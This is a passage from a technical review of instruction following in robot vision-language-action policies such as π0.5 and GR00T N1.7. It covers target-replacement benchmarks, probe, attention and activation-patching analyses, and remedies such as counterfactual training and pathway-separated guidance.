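The researchers paraphrased both types of instruction in 60 of the scenes to check whether the exact wording mattered. Success with spatial instructions fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. With direct instructions, success stayed the same for MolmoAct2 and π0.5 and fell by about 12 points for GR00T. The advantage of direct instructions therefore didn't depend on one particular phrasing.

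Success also fell by 9 to 17 points across five tasks when familiar spatial instructions were given with objects that usually belonged to another task, though the scenes differed in other ways too. There was some evidence that policies could go beyond a trained habit. Every training demonstration with a juggling ball ended with the ball in the bowl, yet none of the three policies defaulted to putting it there when told to place it beside another object.

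### What the developers report

Black and colleagues tested π0.5's language following in mock homes absent from its training data, so the policy couldn't have learned a usual target for those rooms. The robot had to pick up a named object from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or a sink. The researchers placed the target farther away than the other objects and estimated that a policy that ignored language would choose correctly about 20% of the time, the chance rate for five candidates.

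They also trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of unique training samples constant. The robot chose the named object more often as the number of locations rose, and it improved faster on familiar object categories than on new ones. Removing web data from training significantly worsened performance on new categories. These comparisons suggest that varied training helps, though more locations also meant more kinds of household object.

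In *π0.7*, a report on a successor model, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless engineers fine-tuned them for the task. Physical Intelligence says π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. The model can also receive pictures of the desired next state, which a separate image generator produces from the instruction. Success with these pictures should be credited to the whole system, since the image generator may have identified the object.

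Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) devotes 28% of an 85-task benchmark to instruction generalisation, which it defines as understanding when instructions are equivalent. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the term covers paraphrases, typos, other languages and different levels of detail. Most of these changes leave the correct action the same, so they can't demonstrate action grounding. A separate category tests new tasks in new environments, which is closer to testing action grounding but also requires new behaviour. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) claims strong performance on physical GR-1 humanoids, but that result doesn't measure whether the robot chooses the instructed object.

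The most favourable developer result comes from *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which describes a WAM from the robotics company AgiBot. AgiBot tested the model in new scenes, with new backgrounds, lighting and examples of objects, without fine-tuning it for individual tasks. For four of the six types of instruction, which referred to an object's identity, colour, shape or position, the model chose the correct object in at least 90% of trials. This is well above chance, since random choice would give 50% even with only two candidates. The model was weak on instructions about order, as π0.5 was with the apple and banana.

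On a broader set of 100 physical tasks, GE-Act 2.0 succeeded in 44.1% of trials on one robot and 31.1% on another. Choosing the right object is therefore probably not its main difficulty, though the two tests use different tasks. AgiBot also says the model obeyed instructions that conflicted with a movement already under way or with what people usually do in such a scene. These were qualitative demonstrations, so they can't be compared numerically with the target-replacement results.

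### Why the results disagree

The table shows how the main tests differ.

| Test | Usual target in the test scene | Robot training before the test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | one original target per scene | fine-tuning on data from this setup | outside researchers |
| Fang and colleagues | one task with 20 of 22 demonstrations in most scenes | DROID, then fine-tuning on these scenes | outside researchers |
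| Tien-Smith and colleagues | some objects usually belong to one task | fine-tuning on 1,200 varied demonstrations | outside researchers |
| Black and colleagues | none, because the rooms are new | varied household and other robot data | developer |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | none, because the scenes are new | up to 30,000 hours of data, with no fine-tuning per task | developer |

Weak pretraining can't fully explain the failures, because the first four tests all used versions of π0.5. It went to the instructed object in 10.8% of Jiang and colleagues' trials and 64% of trials in Fang and colleagues' four scenes. In Spa-Bench, it completed 83.3% of trials with direct instructions. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps are large, and π0.5 did worst where one target was most strongly associated with the scene.

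Other evidence also points to narrow fine-tuning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that specialised versions of its predecessor generalised little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on. Vo and colleagues argue that training only on actions gradually weakens the link between words and images in the pretrained model. In their own single-object demonstrations, the robot never needed the object's name. In Chen and colleagues' physical trials, training on four layouts instead of one greatly improved success at new positions.

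*MESA* (2026), an evaluation framework for robot policies, reports that the pretraining recipe strongly affected how well policies followed language, especially with new object categories. Fang and colleagues' successes with the cube and basketball also suggest that some of π0.5's knowledge of objects survived fine-tuning. When policies failed in *MESA*, they usually completed no task at all rather than the wrong one, whereas both policies in Jiang and colleagues' trials usually completed the original task.

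Easier instructions explain part of the disagreement. In Spa-Bench, the same policies did much better in the same scenes when the instruction avoided spatial language. In Fang and colleagues' trials, π0.5 distinguished the drinks cans far more reliably than the identical cups. But Jiang and colleagues used ordinary object names, and their policies still failed. Having six candidate objects instead of three can't explain their failures either. More candidates would spread random errors across the objects, but the robot went to the same one in 80.8% of trials.

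Self-reported results are a concern because developers choose the tasks, the training data and which results to publish. Outside researchers can also benefit from weak baselines when they are proposing remedies, as Fang and colleagues and Vo and colleagues were. But outside researchers have reported favourable results too. The Spa-Bench team found high success with direct instructions, and π0.5 did well at choosing objects by category in Zhao and colleagues' simulated InstructMove.

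The evidence therefore suggests that narrow fine-tuning is the main cause of the worst failures and that the type of instruction explains many of the others. It doesn't establish how reliable the developers' broadly trained models are. To find out, outside researchers could run such a model in Jiang and colleagues' six scenes before and after fine-tuning it on one target per scene. If the model chose the instructed object before fine-tuning but went to the trained target afterwards regardless of the instruction, fine-tuning would be the cause. If it failed before fine-tuning too, the developers' favourable scores would probably be due more to their choice of tests.

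## Does the policy register which object was named?

In π0.5, the object's name is present in the internal state and affects the movement, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it often doesn't determine which object the arm goes to. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. A name is readable if an experimenter can recover it from the network's internal state. It influences the action if changing the name changes the movement in any way. It determines the action if changing the name sends the arm to the newly named object. Only this last property is action grounding.

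### Reading the name with a probe

While a policy runs, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the policy unchanged. For a hidden state $h$, it computes one weighted sum for each possible answer $c$ and picks the largest:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \,\big(w_c^\top h + b_c\big)$$

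Jiang and colleagues named each of the six objects in each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, which gave 60 combinations. They averaged the hidden states of each instruction's tokens and trained a probe to identify the named object from that average. On held-out combinations, the probe was almost always right for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. It did equally well on 36 combinations from their physical scenes. Yet in the simulated target-replacement test, the fine-tuned policies rarely went to the newly named object.

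The probe's accuracy isn't very surprising, because the probe reads the hidden states of the instruction's own words, and the 60 instructions differ only in the object's name. A classifier should be able to identify that name as long as the network hasn't erased it. The result therefore rules out the explanation that fine-tuning destroyed the name, but it doesn't show that π0.5 can find the object in the image.

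Grant and colleagues report a similar mismatch. Probes easily distinguished their prompts, which included empty instructions, negations and swapped object names, even where the prompts made little difference to behaviour. Distinguishing an empty instruction from a full one is even easier than recovering a name.

A small example shows why information can be readable without being used. Suppose one part of the hidden state, $n$, stores the name and another part, $z$, stores the scene's usual target, and the network computes its action as

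$$a = W_n\, n + W_z\, z, \qquad W_n = 0$$

A probe trained on $n$ recovers the name perfectly, even though the name never affects the action. Real networks don't separate information so neatly, but a probe can still recover a name that the policy doesn't use, because researchers train the probe separately from the part of the network that produces movements.

Jiang and colleagues also broke the variation in the hidden states of π0.5's instruction tokens into 12 components and measured how much each depended on the named object and how much on the scene. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object in every layer they analysed from the second onward. This is consistent with a policy that learned to rely on the scene, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish a causal link.

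### What attention measurements add

These networks update each token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Researchers have used the weights, called attention, to study how much information the action tokens take from the instruction, and which parts of the image the tokens for the object's name take information from.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the instruction's share of the information reaching the action tokens, counting both the attention weights and the size of what they pass on. For π0.5, the share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. An instruction has far fewer tokens than the images, so a quarter of the total is not obviously small, though the researchers call all these contributions weak. The share is also a poor guide to influence, since random sentences lowered π0.5's success on RoboTwin by about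 24 points despite the instruction's 1.7% share there.

The attention from the object's name to the image is more informative. Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects, one at a time, and measured the attention from the tokens of each object's name to the image patches showing that object. In π0.5, those patches received 6.4 times the image average. They received only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named another object, so the attention depended on the name and not just on how conspicuous the object was. In OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0-FAST and π0, the patches showing the named object received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

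This difference between the π models existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. All three started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which attention from an object's name follows the object when it is moved. π0.5 kept this behavior through its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

An example from Jiang and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they changed the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. But BBQ sauce may be an unusual case. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention favored the soup and the butter when the instruction named them, but showed little preference for the BBQ sauce when it was named.

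The arm may not go to the instructed object even when attention from the object's name is concentrated there. In five target-replacement scenes, attention from the name in π0.5 was 4.5 times the average on the instructed object and 2.3 times the average on the object at its training place, yet the arm usually went to the training place. Researchers have to change something inside the network to find out whether this attention affects the arm.

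### Does changing the name change the movement?

Jiang and colleagues first checked whether changing the instruction affects the movement while the network is still computing it. Their "action lens" passes the action tokens' hidden states from an intermediate layer through the policy's own output stage to produce a provisional movement. They compared the provisional movements for the original and changed instructions, keeping the images, the robot's state and the starting noise the same.

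In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the movement most, followed by the name of another object in the scene and then the name of an absent object. So the name does influence the action, but the measure gives only the size of the change, which could be towards the instructed object or away from it. A lookup policy could also produce this order, since the other objects in the scene all have their own training instructions. Each model's results come from a single successful run.

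Activation patching tests for influence by transplanting part of one run into another. The experimenter runs the policy once with the proper, "clean" instruction and once with a corrupted one, saving the hidden states. A third run uses the corrupted instruction but replaces the state at one layer, $a_\ell$, with the saved clean state. If $\mathcal{M}$ measures the error in the predicted movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

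$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

A large drop in error means the layer carries information from the instruction, and the movement depends on that information. Testing each layer this way takes a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from gradients.

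*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied both methods to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from demonstrations of LIBERO's Long tasks. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions, such as "right plate" instead of "left plate". They reacted much less to rewordings and to the names of absent objects.

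In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated mainly in the early layers where the action part of the network takes input from the vision-language part. In π0.5, they were concentrated in the earliest layers and some later ones. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, closely matched activation patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so a map of π0.5 based on attribution patching alone would be unreliable.

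Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration, so their results show where language influences the movement, but not whether the model interpreted the language correctly. They also chose moments at random, which may understate the effect of names. Once the arm is close to an object, the image shows which one it is heading for, so the instruction matters less.

### Two routes from the name to the arm

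Zhang and colleagues tested whether π0.5 uses its ability to locate the named object. The instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. The researchers blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the text.

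The experiment used the five LIBERO-Object swap tasks from the behavioural tests. If π0.5 doesn't use visual information about the named object, blocking the image route should make no difference. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the training place, blocking that route should increase the number of correct reaches.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
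| None | 29 |
| Image route | 0 |
| Direct route | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

Blocking the image route eliminated every correct reach, so π0.5 uses the image to find the named object at least sometimes. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. The same instruction therefore helps the arm find the moved object through the image tokens but pulls it back to the training position through the direct route.

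These stricter counts exclude reaches in the two tasks where the object landed at the suite's other target position, so they may understate how often the arm reached the object. If each task had 40 trials, only 120 trials could count, and the arm reached the object in 64 of them, just over half. In the rest, the arm missed the object even with the direct route blocked, so the policy's tendency to take that route can't be the only problem.

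In unchanged scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

### The same routes on the original tasks

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already made similar cuts on the original LIBERO tasks, with 200 trials per suite. One cut stopped π0.5's action tokens from reading any text. Another blocked the exchange of information between its image and text tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

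| What the researchers blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens reading text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Exchange between image and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

The Goal column is the most informative because a policy that ignores the instruction can score at most 10% on it. π0.5 scored 96.5% when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text, so the instruction must have reached them through the image tokens. On these trained tasks, the instruction determines what the robot does. This doesn't prove that π0.5 finds the named object, since the image tokens could also carry a location memorized in training.

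With both cuts, no language reaches the action tokens. The scores are then close to those Fang and colleagues measured with an empty instruction, which suggests that the cuts work as intended.

In the Long column, success fell to 39.0% when the action tokens couldn't read the text, mostly because this cut also hid two tokens that aren't part of the instruction, a marker that opens the text and a newline. When Shi and colleagues hid only the instruction's words, average success over the four suites fell by just 1.3 points, so success on Long must have stayed at about 82% or higher. The drop to 39.0% is therefore not good evidence that long tasks need direct access to the words. π0.5 also did better on Long with both cuts than with either one, so some of the failures must come from disrupted computation rather than missing information.

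The disruption is even clearer in OpenVLA, whose success fell to 0% in every suite when its action tokens were cut off from the text. A lack of instructions can't explain the zero in the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task. Shi and colleagues warn that their cuts show what a network needs under one intervention, and that the resulting failures may differ from those that occur naturally.

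One of Shi and colleagues' results fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If the direct route could select a remembered place by itself, π0.5 should still do well on Goal when only the exchange between image and text is blocked, but it scored 11.5%. However, the two groups didn't block exactly the same connections. Shi and colleagues also stopped the text tokens from attending to the image, and the direct route may depend on that attention. It's also possible that the direct route only strengthens a selection made elsewhere in the network.

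### Injecting the state of another task

Chen and colleagues gave the policy the internal state of another task. They started with the 45 Goal runs in which a changed instruction had made π0.5 carry out the wrong demonstrated task. For each run, they kept the image fixed and computed π0.5's internal state under each of the ten training instructions. In 34 of the 45 runs, the state under the changed instruction was most similar to the state for the task the robot carried out. Word matching had identified that task in only 22 runs. The internal state therefore contains information about which demonstrated task the policy will carry out, beyond what can be inferred from the wording.

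Chen and colleagues then replaced the state during complete runs in the Object suite. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 50 pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also present in the first task's scene.
2. They computed π0.5's internal state from the second task's instruction and its opening image.
3. They ran the first task with its own scene and instruction, but at every step gave the action tokens the saved state from the second task.
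4. They recorded which object the arm ended nearer to, in four runs per pair.

The arm ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs that kept the original state. GR00T N1.7 gave a similar result, with 121 of 200. Neither model completed the second task, and both stopped completing the first, which they had completed in every control run.

This shows that the state affects where the arm goes, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the object's name. The injected state also contained an image of another scene and did not update as the arm moved. An arm that moved erratically might end closer to the second object about half the time, so the comparison with zero exaggerates how well the state directs the arm.

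A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the instruction better. Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed and, for a single prediction, replaced only the final-layer state with one computed from a different instruction. The change in movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstrated path for the new instruction and 0.18 with the paths for other tasks (1 would mean the same direction). Changing the instruction therefore shifts the movement partly towards the new task, though the policy could still be reproducing a memorized path.

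Grant and colleagues injected states much closer to the output. They recorded the hidden states of π0.5's action tokens in two late layers during one task, then inserted them step by step during another. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, both close to the 50% expected if the movement resembled the recorded task and the current one equally often.

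On a physical arm, Grant and colleagues recorded the network's internal states, moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and then injected the recorded states. In all 50 trials, the gripper closed at the old position, on another block or on empty air. They conclude that the policy's movements are bound to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. But the injected states came from so late in the network that they may have contained little more than the movement itself. Replaying them also left the policy little chance to respond to the new scene. In Chen and colleagues' runs, which used no injection, π0.5 usually followed an object that had moved 10 cm.

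### Different causes behind the same failure

The studies agree that π0.5 still encodes the object's name after fine-tuning and that the name influences its movements. They differ on why the name so often fails to determine which object the robot targets. Jiang and colleagues emphasise how little the instruction contributes to the action. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the instruction's direct route to the action tokens improved the robot's choice of object, which suggests that the instruction has a strong effect but partly the wrong one. Such cuts are better evidence than attention shares because they change the robot's behaviour.

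Their explanation doesn't carry over to π0, though it also returns to the training place after a swap. Blocking π0's direct route made no difference, with the arm going to the training place in 198 of 200 trials, compared with 197 before. Blocking the image route sent it to the suite's other target position in 72 trials. The image route therefore seems to help keep the arm at the training place in π0, whereas in π0.5 it helps the arm find the object. Because the same connections can work differently even in two closely related models, findings about π0.5 can't be assumed to apply to GR00T N1.7 or to a WAM.

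The cause of failure also varies between objects within π0.5. For the soup and the butter, attention from the object's name falls on the moved object, and the robot reaches correctly more often after either strengthening the image route's effect or weakening the direct route's effect. For the BBQ sauce, neither change helps. A behavioural benchmark would show only that the robot often fails to reach each of the three objects after a swap.

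Internal evidence can help researchers choose a remedy. If a policy can locate the object but the arm goes elsewhere, adjusting how the network uses the instruction may be enough. Zhang and colleagues built a guidance method on that idea. If the policy can't connect the name to the object, it probably needs more training. Behavioural tests are still necessary. The probe recovered the named object almost perfectly from GR00T N1.7, and only the target-replacement test showed that the robot hardly ever went to it.

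## Which changes to data or inference make policies follow the instruction?

When objects are relocated, the largest gains come from adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. Failures on new instructions are harder to fix, and none of the remedies below raises average success on LIBERO-PRO's Task tests above 40%.

Each remedy also tests an explanation of the failures. If policies fail because their demonstrations never required them to look for the object, more varied demonstrations should help, but more demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't. If a policy can already locate the object but something else overrides this ability, changing how it computes its actions should help without retraining.

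### Same instruction, different required action

Chen and colleagues propose Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which adds demonstrations where the instruction stays the same but the original movement would fail. In the soup scene, the original demonstration has the soup on the left. A mirrored copy has the soup on the right and a path that leads right. A policy that has memorized one location for the soup can't fit both demonstrations.

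For LIBERO, the researchers generate these copies automatically:

1. They mirror the layout of the scene, and in some tasks also shift objects.
2. They transform the gripper's path in the same way.
3. A controller follows the new path in the simulator and records the resulting movements.
4. They keep the copy only if the robot completes the task.

ECT also changes how training uses the demonstrations. It puts each original $(s,\ell,a)$ and its counterpart $(s',\ell,a')$ into the same update of the network's weights:

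$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(s,\ell,a) + L_\theta(s',\ell,a')\big]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the usual imitation loss, so pairing adds no new reward for using the scene or the instruction.

To separate the effects of the two parts, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without each one, using the same number of steps and batch size, and three random seeds. They kept π0.5's language model frozen in all runs. The table gives success rates, in per cent, after a position swap.

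| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 |
| With added demonstrations | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 |
| With added demonstrations, paired | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 |

The added demonstrations account for about 20 of the 23 points gained. With both parts, success on the original tasks fell by at most one point in any suite.

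The researchers checked whether mirroring had reproduced the test layouts. Objects in a test layout were on average at least 6.4 cm from their positions in the nearest added layout, whereas ordinary variation within a task is under 2 cm. Individual objects could still have been in familiar places, because this measure averages over the whole layout.

GR00T N1.7 gained less. After training on the added demonstrations from all four suites, its success rate after a swap was 38.2% on Spatial, 7.0% on Object, 17.4% on Goal and 16.2% on Long. The official checkpoints had scored 2.2% or less, but each had trained on a single suite, so training on all four may explain part of the gain.

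### The same number of demonstrations on a physical arm

Chen and colleagues' physical experiment controls for the amount of data. They trained each π0.5 model on 400 demonstrations of a UR5e arm putting one of four objects in a box. One model got 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The others got 25 per object in each of four layouts, which were mirror images of one another.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
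|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New object at unseen positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

The last row is the best evidence on whether the policy chooses the instructed object, because a policy that goes to a remembered place would take the wrong can. One of the mirrored layouts matched the swapped arrangement, so for this test the researchers used separate models trained on four layouts that did not include it. The difference between 30 and 35 successes at unseen positions could easily be due to chance.

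Pairing had a larger effect on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must complete chains of five tasks. Its three training scenes have the drawer, slider, switch and button in different places, so the original data already includes demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions. Pairing those demonstrations, without adding data, raised the share of completed chains in a fourth scene from 57.6% to 75.6%.

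This result comes from one training run per condition. Pairing also changes how often each demonstration appears in training, and the two halves of a pair share the same random noise, so it's unclear why pairing helps. CALVIN's score doesn't separate choosing the right object from handling it.

### When the scene doesn't show which action is required

In their first version of ECT for the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes front to back, which reduced success on the original tasks from 94.2% to 23.8%.

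Front-to-back mirroring changes where the arm has to go, but it leaves the most prominent things in similar parts of the camera image. The policy gets two different correct movements for the same instruction and nearly the same image. It can learn both but has little information for choosing between them. Left-to-right mirroring makes the difference visible, and with it the policy kept 93.2% success on the original tasks. Adding a shift to the front-to-back mirroring also solved the problem, with 97.4% success.

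A policy that picked one of two movements at random once per trial would succeed about half the time. π0.5 may have scored lower because it switched between the movements during a trial, since it generates a new action chunk every few steps.

Making the scenes distinguishable restored success on the original tasks, but it didn't by itself teach the policy to find swapped objects. These runs used only the Object suite and a lighter form of fine-tuning. Success after a swap was 1.0% to 7.6% for the three constructions that preserved the original skill. GR00T N1.7 likewise scored 0.0% after training on the Object suite's added demonstrations alone.

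A likely reason is that each mirrored Object scene still has only one task, so a policy can learn where to go in each version without reading the instruction. Training on all four suites includes Goal, where the policy needs the instruction.

### Different instructions in the same scene

Adding instructions to a fixed scene removes the scene shortcut. CAST (Glossop and colleagues, 2025) does this by relabelling data, keeping the observation but changing the instruction and the matching action. Hou and Zhao used a scripted controller to record about 150 demonstrations per task for 16 of LangGap's 59 new tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 on various data mixtures. The table gives success rates in per cent.

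| Training tasks | Tested on | Released π0.5 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | that task | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new and 1 original, all from Spatial | the 5 new tasks | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| The same 5 new and all 40 original | the 5 new tasks | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new, from three suites | the 16 new tasks | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| The same 16 new and all 40 original | the 16 new tasks | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% shows that π0.5 can learn the movement, but a policy trained on one task doesn't need an instruction. Hou and Zhao attribute this result to memorisation. The 28% (14 successes in 50 trials) isn't strong evidence of language use either, because a policy that ignored the instruction could average up to 20% if the five tasks share a scene.

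The training also didn't carry over to other instructions. After training on 16 new and 40 original tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 20.4% of trials across all 59 new tasks, compared with 21.4% before. Its success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

In RoboFollow, π0.5 learned up to 16 tasks per scene almost perfectly, so Hou and Zhao go too far when they conclude from these results that current VLAs have a fundamental limit. They trained a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, with eight examples per update, and their policy performed poorly even on tasks it had trained on. That setup may have caused the poor performance, rather than the model or the idea of varying the instructions.

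A small physical experiment by Fang and colleagues gave better results. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, successes rose from 3 of 40 with no demonstrations to 8 with one and 22 with two. The extra demonstrations also taught the movements, so better choice of object or destination may explain only part of the gain.

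### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues tried to get more from existing demonstrations by changing the training objective. Their method, LangForce, is based on how much more likely an action becomes once the policy knows the instruction:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid v,\ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \frac{p(\ell \mid a,v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

Here $v$ is the camera image. The right-hand side is large when the instruction is much easier to guess from the image and action together than from the image alone. Maximising it should favour actions that depend on the instruction.

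LangForce adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model, and only their hidden states reach the part that outputs actions. During training, the model processes each example twice, once with the new tokens before the instruction, where they can take in only the image, and once with them after it, where they can take in both. The model learns to predict the action from either version, and an additional term rewards it when the image-only tokens help it predict the instruction. The robot uses only the version with the instruction, so the method adds no computation at run time.

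On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success over four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. The policies compared differ in both the objective and the route by which information reaches the action part, so either could be responsible for the gain. The test also keeps each task's own instruction, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the policy would go to another object when told to.

Even in theory, the objective can help only where the data already pairs similar scenes with different instructions. If a scene always comes with one instruction, the image determines the instruction, so $p(\ell \mid v)$ is 1 and no action can raise the ratio above 1. The image-only tokens also contain only information from the image, so rewarding them for predicting the instruction could encourage the network to guess the task from the scene, which is not what the formula measures.

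### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Fang and colleagues' Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) leaves the policy's weights unchanged. At each step it computes one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues use 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

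The training-free version gets $a_{\text{uncond}}$ by giving the same policy an empty instruction. The other version trains a separate policy on images alone. The table shows average LIBERO-CF scores in per cent. Each cell lists the scores of the ordinary policy, the training-free version and the version with an image-only policy, in that order.

| Policy | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Completed training task |
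|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |

CAG reduces how often the robot completes the training task more than it increases how often the robot completes the instructed one. With the trained image-only policy, π0.5's completion rate fell by 24.7 percentage points on the training task and rose by 8.5 points on the instructed task.

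In these scenes, OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost the same with a new instruction as with no instruction, so the training-free version of CAG had almost no difference to amplify. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that CAG can't supply a skill the policy lacks. CAG also can't link the instruction to the action if the policy hasn't learned that link.

In physical trials, the version with a trained image-only policy raised π0.5's rate of choosing the right target by 9.4 points and its success rate by 17.2 points on average. Computing an action chunk took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the second network nearly doubled the memory needed.

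Fang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a single policy to work both with and without instructions by randomly removing the instruction during training. For π0.5, this reduced contact with the instructed object on CF-Spatial from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance. When a scene has one usual task, removing the instruction gives the network more practice at choosing the action from the image.

### Why amplification can strengthen the wrong response

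Amplifying the instruction's effect on the actions helps only if that effect moves the arm towards the named object. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found two effects, both of which CAG amplifies: the instruction guides the arm to a moved object through the image tokens, but pulls it back to the object's training position through the direct route to the action tokens.

As a simplified example, suppose the image route pushes the arm 1 unit towards the moved soup and the direct route pushes it 2 units the other way, towards where the soup was during training. The instruction's total effect is then 1 unit in the wrong direction, and CAG with $\omega = 1.5$ adds another half unit.

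Zhang and colleagues observed this with the real policy when they ran the training-free version of CAG after a position swap. π0.5's reaches for the soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most trials the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training. Reaches for the orange juice increased, so the effect differs between objects.

Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), adjusts the two routes separately. Let $v$ now be the velocity that π0.5 predicts when it turns noise into an action chunk. The method computes $v$ again with each route blocked and takes the differences:

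$$v_g = v - v[\text{image tokens can't read object names}]$$

$$v_d = v - v[\text{action tokens can't read the instruction}]$$

It then strengthens the first effect and removes the second:

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

PSG needs no training and no information about where the object is. It changes only the arm's motion and leaves the gripper's opening and closing to the original policy.

After position changes in the Object suite, PSG raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The most striking case is the milk, which π0.5 reached in 46 of 50 trials with PSG and in none without it. PSG did not change the weights, so π0.5 must already have had much of the ability it needed.

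The method didn't help with the BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't direct π0.5's attention to the right object. For objects moved more than 30 cm in the Goal scene, the method raised the rate of reaching for them from 24% to 50%. Pushing the arm towards the object's true position instead of using $v_g$ raised the rate to 81%, so π0.5's own estimate of the direction was often too weak or inaccurate.

PSG's scores may be slightly too favourable. Zhang and colleagues chose its two strength settings using 11 tasks and ten starting states that were also among the 50 in the evaluation. The Object reach rates also include reaches at the suite's other target position, which the stricter count excludes.

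In Zhang and colleagues' runs, both methods lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks, from its normal 96.7% to 87.7% with CAG and 95.2% with PSG. Fang and colleagues report no loss on trained tasks, but only for their physical trials, which used the separately trained image-only policy.

### Which causes the gains support

The table compares the remedies on LIBERO-PRO. "Original" is the average success rate over all four suites, and the other two columns are averages over Spatial, Object and Goal. The first five rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the last three from Chen and colleagues. RSS is a trained method from Zhan and colleagues that also strengthens the instruction's effect relative to a prediction made without it. Their own developers reported the original-task scores for RSS and *APT*.

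| Policy | Original | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, released | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| π0.5 with training-free CAG | 87.7 | 29.6 | 32.1 |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2 | 44.7 | 34.3 |
| *APT* | 96.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 |
| RSS | 96.6 | 46.1 | 37.1 |
| π0.5, language model frozen | 95.5 | 44.1 | 22.0 |
| π0.5, language model frozen, with ECT | 96.5 | 66.9 | 29.7 |
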